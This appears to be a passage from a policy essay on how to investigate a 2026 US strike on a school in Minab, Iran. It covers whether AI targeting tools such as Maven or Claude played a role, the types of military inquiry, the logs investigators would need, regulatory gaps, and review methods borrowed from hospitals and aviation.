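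The most serious objection is that the states that fight most have the least reason to join. Payments may also be too small to change what they do. At the 1996 rate, a state would pay about $39 million for the 157 people Airwars identified by name as killed in Minab, a small sum compared with the cost of a war. Some people fear that putting a price on deaths would come to look like permission to kill. This objection seems weaker, because Crootof's approach would leave criminal law in place for deliberate attacks, and states usually pay nothing for accidents today. An enemy might also put civilians near its bases to make attacks more expensive, so the rules would have to specify who pays in such cases.

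The main danger for accident investigation is that a payment could end the inquiry. Once a government has paid the families, it may feel less pressure to publish what went wrong. A compensation scheme could require it to publish the cause along with the payment, but governments would probably ask to exempt secrets.

### Who blamed AI first?

In the Minab case, critics and the press blamed AI before any official did. The strike came days after the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Crootof writes that the timing set off speculation about Claude. Unnamed officials later listed overreliance on AI among the causes, which is a criticism of the people who relied on it. No named American official appears to have publicly blamed an AI system for the strike.

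In April 2024, journalists reported that an Israeli military program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

Governments have good reasons not to blame AI. They are buying more of it, and a public failure would make those purchases harder to justify. Blaming a model also raises the question of why nobody verified the target, which the law requires people to do. So far, there is less evidence that governments will use AI as a scapegoat for a strike than that they will clear it too easily or say nothing.

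That could change when a government falls out with a supplier. The Pentagon could gain by blaming Claude, because a failure would help justify its decision to drop Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in clearing Claude of blame for this strike, although it had warned that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Crootof finds that warning credible because contractors rarely play down their own products. But the warning was about weapons that attack without human approval, so it is not evidence that Claude made a mistake about the school.

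## Who investigates, and with what records

Logs could show whether Claude had any part in choosing the Minab school as a target, but only if someone kept them and investigators had the authority to demand them. Whether investigators get the logs depends partly on the kind of inquiry a government opens. An officer investigating misconduct will ask who broke a rule and may never ask which version of a model was running.

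### How the type of inquiry shapes the answer

After a misfire, a government can choose among several kinds of inquiry, and it sometimes runs more than one.

| Inquiry | Main question | Use of witnesses' statements | What investigators can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military safety investigation | How can we prevent another accident? | Investigators can promise confidentiality | Whether somebody neglected a duty |
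| Command or disciplinary investigation | What happened, and did anyone break a rule? | Commanders can use them to punish people | Faults that broke no rule |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Did our forces probably harm civilians? | Staff may rely on records and reports instead | Why it happened |
| Independent civil investigation | What was the probable cause? | Investigators usually publish them | Anything the military withholds |

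The Pentagon's instruction on mishaps lets safety investigators promise a witness confidentiality. Commanders then can't use the statement, or the investigators' analysis, to discipline anyone. The public can't see this material either. In 1973 an Air Force pilot was seriously injured when he ejected from his aircraft, and the companies that made his ejection equipment later asked for the confidential statements. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984) that the Air Force could withhold them.

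Under Army Regulation 15-6, the commander who orders an investigation appoints the investigating officer, sets the questions and decides whether to accept the findings. Such an investigation can still identify several kinds of failure. After an American aircraft attacked the medical facility in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the Pentagon published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages. The report attributed the attack to human error and failures of procedure and equipment, and the military disciplined 16 people.

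In a civilian-harm assessment, staff decide whether an American operation more likely than not killed or injured civilians. They can answer yes without learning anything about the software, because the question is about the result. An assessment may be the only inquiry a victim's family gets, but it is a poor substitute for an accident investigation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency, has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. Manufacturers and operators supply technical help, but the board writes the conclusions. Nobody can use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. It normally has no authority over accidents that involve only military aircraft, but it did investigate the collision between an Army Black Hawk and an airliner that killed 67 people in Washington in January 2025. The board tested similar Black Hawks, a type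 still in service, and published its findings. It found altimeters that read 80 to 130 feet too low in flight, so a crew could be flying higher than it realized.

Some countries also let a civilian body investigate accidents in the armed forces. In 2016 a mortar shell exploded early and killed two Dutch soldiers in Mali. The Dutch Safety Board traced the accident to the purchase of the ammunition ten years earlier, when the defence ministry skipped some of its own checks because it assumed the United States had done them. The defence minister resigned. An officer appointed by a local commander could have discovered the same thing, but would have had to judge people far above that commander.

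### Should safety and discipline stay apart?

The US Air Force uses separate boards for safety and accident investigations. The safety board usually goes first. It then gives the wreckage, flight data and other factual evidence to the accident board, which interviews the witnesses again and writes a public report. The accident board never receives the confidential statements made to the safety board.

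The main argument for separating safety investigations from those that assign blame is that witnesses who fear punishment give unreliable evidence. The F-15 pilots who shot down the Black Hawks over Iraq faced possible homicide charges, and their accounts changed within a week. Safety investigators can also warn other units within days that a classifier mislabels steep approaches, because they don't have to prove who was at fault first.

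Critics can reply that confidentiality protects institutions as well as witnesses. Families can't check an analysis that is withheld from them. Memories fade before the second set of interviews, and a person who admits serious neglect to the safety board may escape punishment if nobody else finds out. It is also hard to measure how much more candid a promise of confidentiality makes people, since nobody can interview the same witness with and without it.

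The Air Force can make the same promise of confidentiality to a contractor's engineers, which matters more with AI than it did with ejection seats. An engineer might admit to a safety board that the company knew about a weakness in a model, and a family suing the company might never find out. Without the promise, the engineer might say nothing and the weakness might stay in the software.

Keeping the two boards' investigations separate still seems worthwhile, provided the separation covers only witness statements and investigators' conclusions. Model versions, inputs, alerts and test results are factual evidence, like aircraft wreckage, and both boards should have them. If the safety board withheld a model's logs because engineers had explained them in confidence, the accident board would have to judge the operator without knowing what the software had done.

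### The Minab inquiry

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. *A US general is leading probe into Iran school strike* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put a general from outside Central Command in charge. Hegseth said the investigation would take "as long as necessary".

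The general, whom the Pentagon has not named, sent a first version of the report to Central Command in April, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The general came from outside Central Command, but the report went to the command whose decisions it examined, including those of the officers who had drawn up the coordinates for the strike.

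Cohen also found that the military had skipped a standard step in its battle damage assessment, which is done after a strike in up to three stages. Analysts had finished the first two stages within a week, which was enough to show that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant images and other intelligence.

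A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigators should have no connection to any agency involved in the strike. That concern is reasonable, because the DIA maintained the database that contained the wrong label and would have been reviewing its own work. But the general could have used a DIA review as one piece of evidence and had someone else check it. One of Cohen's sources said both inquiries could have run at the same time.

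The same source offered a less flattering explanation. Senior leaders, the source said, didn't want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage review contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and the DIA's director later lost his job. Whatever the motive, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the Minab strike. The secrecy of the command investigation made it harder for commanders who were still attacking Iran to use that information to avoid another mistake. Safety investigators would normally try to get such a warning out quickly.

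Senior officials also commented on the facts before the findings were public. In May, Admiral Cooper said the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise-missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Satellite images, however, show that a fence had separated the building from the base years earlier. In June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). He later told Fox News that he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

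In June, senators drafted a defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reported the same month that officials might classify the whole report. On 13 July, 25 Democrats asked in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) for the full investigation, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was "ongoing".

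A second letter was more useful for finding the cause. In it, Kaine (2026), one of the 25, asked how analysts report doubts about a target and what happens to the target afterwards. The answers would help explain why the analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database. Kaine also asked who still had to approve the report and by what criteria, and set a deadline of 14 August.

In October, International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) said that top Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News's summary of a Bloomberg story. A month after the 3 November elections, the Pentagon had still not published it.

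Some of the delay may have been justified. The official who spoke to Cohen said the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps, and the reported chain of causes supports that. But the date of an election does not affect how long it takes to trace those failures. Central Command admitted its mistake 19 days after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, and the Kunduz report took a little under seven months. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, listed both among earlier cases in which the Pentagon had released more detail sooner.

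The military's own civilian-harm system was poorly prepared to fill the gap. ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a 13 May report by the Pentagon's inspector general that found a systematic failure to carry out the department's policy on civilian harm.

### The records investigators would need

An inquiry with complete access can still fail if nobody recorded the right things. These six records would go a long way towards separating the four kinds of cause:

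| Record | What it helps investigators decide |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a replay uses the system that was running that day |
| Inputs and the date of each | Whether the model misread good data or repeated old data |
| What the screen showed, including alerts | Whether the operator had a reason to doubt the output |
| Time spent on each review | Whether anyone could have checked, and whether they tried |
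| Overrides and the reasons for them | How often people disagreed with the software, and whether they were right |
| Staffing, shifts and quotas | Whether the organization made a proper check possible |

None of these records is enough alone. Suppose a log shows that two reviewers each approved a false target after 20 seconds. One had 1,400 targets to clear in an eight-hour shift, which left about 20 seconds for each. The other had only 100, which left nearly five minutes for each, so the quick approval looks much more like operator error. An investigator who had the review times but not the workloads would treat the two reviewers alike.

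A log needs to record both when someone took an image and when the software received it, because an image that reached Maven on the morning of a strike might be seven years old. For a database entry, the useful date is when a person last checked it against another source. The date of the last edit can mislead, because a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake can make a ten-year-old judgement look new.

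Storage cost is a weak excuse for not keeping most of these records. Saving a one-megabyte screenshot for each of 1,000 targets would take one gigabyte a day. Live video and copies of large models take more space, but a military could keep only the video from around the time of each decision and store one copy of each model version.

Somebody also has to protect the records from loss and alteration. In 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed dozens of civilians. An independent commission published its report in January 2025 without access to the video of the strike, which the defence ministry believed had been overwritten. The ministry found the video at an air base about two months later. An armed force could make alterations detectable by giving an inspector general the hash of each day's logs, since an altered log would no longer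 match its hash.

### What the rules require

Most rules for military AI set a general aim and leave record-keeping to whoever runs the system. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for AI to be "traceable", with methods, data sources and documentation that its staff can audit. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons repeats the idea but largely doesn't cover decision-support platforms, which prepare decisions for people. The United States also launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration is broad enough to include decision support, but it isn't binding and calls only for a state's own defence personnel to be able to audit the system.

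NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, also lists traceability among its principles. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so traceability is now a practical matter for its members. None of these American and NATO texts requires a military to record what the operator's screen showed or how long a review took. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI gives more detail on how defence teams should assess and document a system's risks.

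Civilian law can be much more exact. The European Union's AI Act requires the logs of remote face-recognition systems to show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. An investigator would want similar records for Minab. Police forces will have to keep these logs, but the Act exempts systems built or used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require an army to log a match that leads to a missile strike.

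The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not closed this gap. The expert group agreed on eleven principles in 2019, which include accountability and a responsible chain of human command but do not list the records to keep. The group then worked until 2026 on elements of a possible agreement, and some states wanted systems to be traceable and explainable. Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons would do little for a case like Minab, where people approved the strike. The General Assembly began a separate discussion of military AI in 2024. That discussion is broad enough to cover targeting software, but it started with a request for states' views and no proposed duties.

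A rule modelled on the face-recognition log would be a sensible start for decision-support systems, but a military would also have to record the reviewer's workload and the age of the data.

### What outsiders can find without the records

Outsiders have established a good deal about Minab. Researchers at Airwars spent months identifying the dead from public material, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* contrasts that open record with the Pentagon's silence. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the strike from video, human rights reports and interviews. The Jerusalem Post reports that a UN mission asked to visit the site but did not get permission, so the US government is not the only obstacle to investigation.

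This kind of evidence is good for showing what a building looked like and who died there, and it can also show that a label was out of date. Outsiders can therefore make a strong case that something went wrong with the data. They mostly have to guess about operator error and model error, because the evidence can't show which alerts appeared, how long a reviewer looked, or whether a model proposed the target.

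They may not even know that AI was involved. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. That night, a man named Barakat was riding home from work with two friends about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound, but Maven's computer vision detected the friends' vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

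*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, takes its account of Maven's role from a book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, published only this year. The US military had rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the result. For nearly seven years, outsiders who studied the case had no reason to ask about a model's role.

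On this account, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander wrongly judged its occupants to be a threat. But the helicopters would probably not have fired on the vehicle if nobody had noticed it, so Maven's detection passes the counterfactual test and counts as a cause of the deaths even though it was correct. An inquiry that looked only for model errors would have missed this. To judge the commander, investigators would need to know what else the screen showed and how much time there was to find out who was in the vehicle.

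Shabibi focuses mainly on Somalia. Manson reports that Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, the same month as in Iraq and Syria, and that engineers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Shabibi used Maven's arrival date to examine how civilian harm changed as AI was introduced. Harm increased, and he found no evidence that the AI had reduced it.

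The second half of that finding is stronger. People who promote targeting AI often say that it will spare civilians, and a fall in harm after 2017 would have supported that claim. But a rise in harm doesn't show that Maven caused it, because other things changed too. In March 2017 Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes that year, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the danger per strike had stayed the same, the increase from 35 to 63 would have raised expected harm by 80%.

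Harm per strike is a better measure than total harm, but looser rules can make each strike more dangerous, and local reporters may document more deaths as a campaign attracts attention. Harm per strike also would not show whether Maven led the military to carry out more strikes.

A more convincing study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms is still classified. The Pentagon could make the comparison itself and publish the totals without naming any targets. Until it does, the Somalia findings are a good reason to doubt claims that AI has reduced harm, but they are weak evidence about what caused any particular death.

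### Methods from hospitals and aviation

Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to AI that doctors use. They call their method blame-free but not accountability-free, because each review must end with a repair, a named person in charge of it and a deadline.

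The doctor or nurse first records the AI's input and output, what a safe answer would have been, and what they did next. Investigators then add the model's version and settings, the origin and completeness of its data, and any logs. This process would suit a targeting cell, where a reviewer on shift can't carry out a technical investigation but can preserve the evidence for one. Near misses also lead to a review, so one would follow if a reviewer caught a school on a target list.

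In one of their examples, a new patient asks for more methotrexate, an arthritis drug. Patients should take it once a week, but the label on her bottle says daily, which could kill her. The AI follows the label and recommends a daily dose. Mui and colleagues classify the case in four steps:

- the trigger is the incomplete medical history and the wrong label
- the mechanism is the AI's acceptance of a bad source
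- the effect on care is a dangerous prescription
- the repair includes an automatic check of the dose frequency and a review by a pharmacist.

This closely resembles the wrong label at Minab, but military investigators would probably have to list several mechanisms for that one event because the reported chain of failures was much longer.

Their most useful rule concerns missing evidence. If nobody kept the logs or knows which model was running, the reviewers still classify the failure as well as they can, and they record the gap as a weakness that may need its own repair. Under this rule, a military that reported the AI's role as "undetermined" would also have to say which record was missing and who would make sure it existed next time.

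The evidence for the method is thin. Two clinicians classified five example cases on all four steps and agreed on all 20 answers. But both co-wrote the paper, and one had devised the framework, so their agreement is little guide to whether outsiders would agree. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the method on new cases as they occur. They also want the reviewers to be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, which would be difficult in a targeting cell that depends on Palantir's engineers to explain the software.

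Aviation has a way to learn about errors that harmed nobody. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to send reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names. NASA has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. A similar scheme for targeting staff could collect cases where they disagreed with a model's output but no inquiry followed, as long as somebody outside the chain of command received the reports.

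Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a false weapon to the image of a bag to test whether the screener notices. If a targeting system similarly added known false targets to a reviewer's queue, commanders could learn before an accident how many the reviewer catches. The system would have to make it impossible for a test target to reach a weapon. Running the tests on a training copy of the software would be safer, but reviewers may behave differently when they know it's an exercise.

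Secrecy makes all of these methods harder for militaries to adopt. A hospital can remove a patient's name and share the case, but if a military published the conditions in which its classifier fails, an enemy could create them. Reviews of this kind in American hospitals can qualify for legal privilege, which encourages candour. In a military that already classifies most of its evidence, the same privilege could leave the public with no information about a failure.

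A small civilian team could solve some of this if it had security clearances, access to the original records and permission to publish its conclusions without the technical detail. METR's researchers did something similar when they read the records of OpenAI's agents, though they covered only part of that case. A cleared team could tell the public when somebody last checked the Minab entry, which alerts appeared and how long the reviewers had, without helping Iran fool a classifier.
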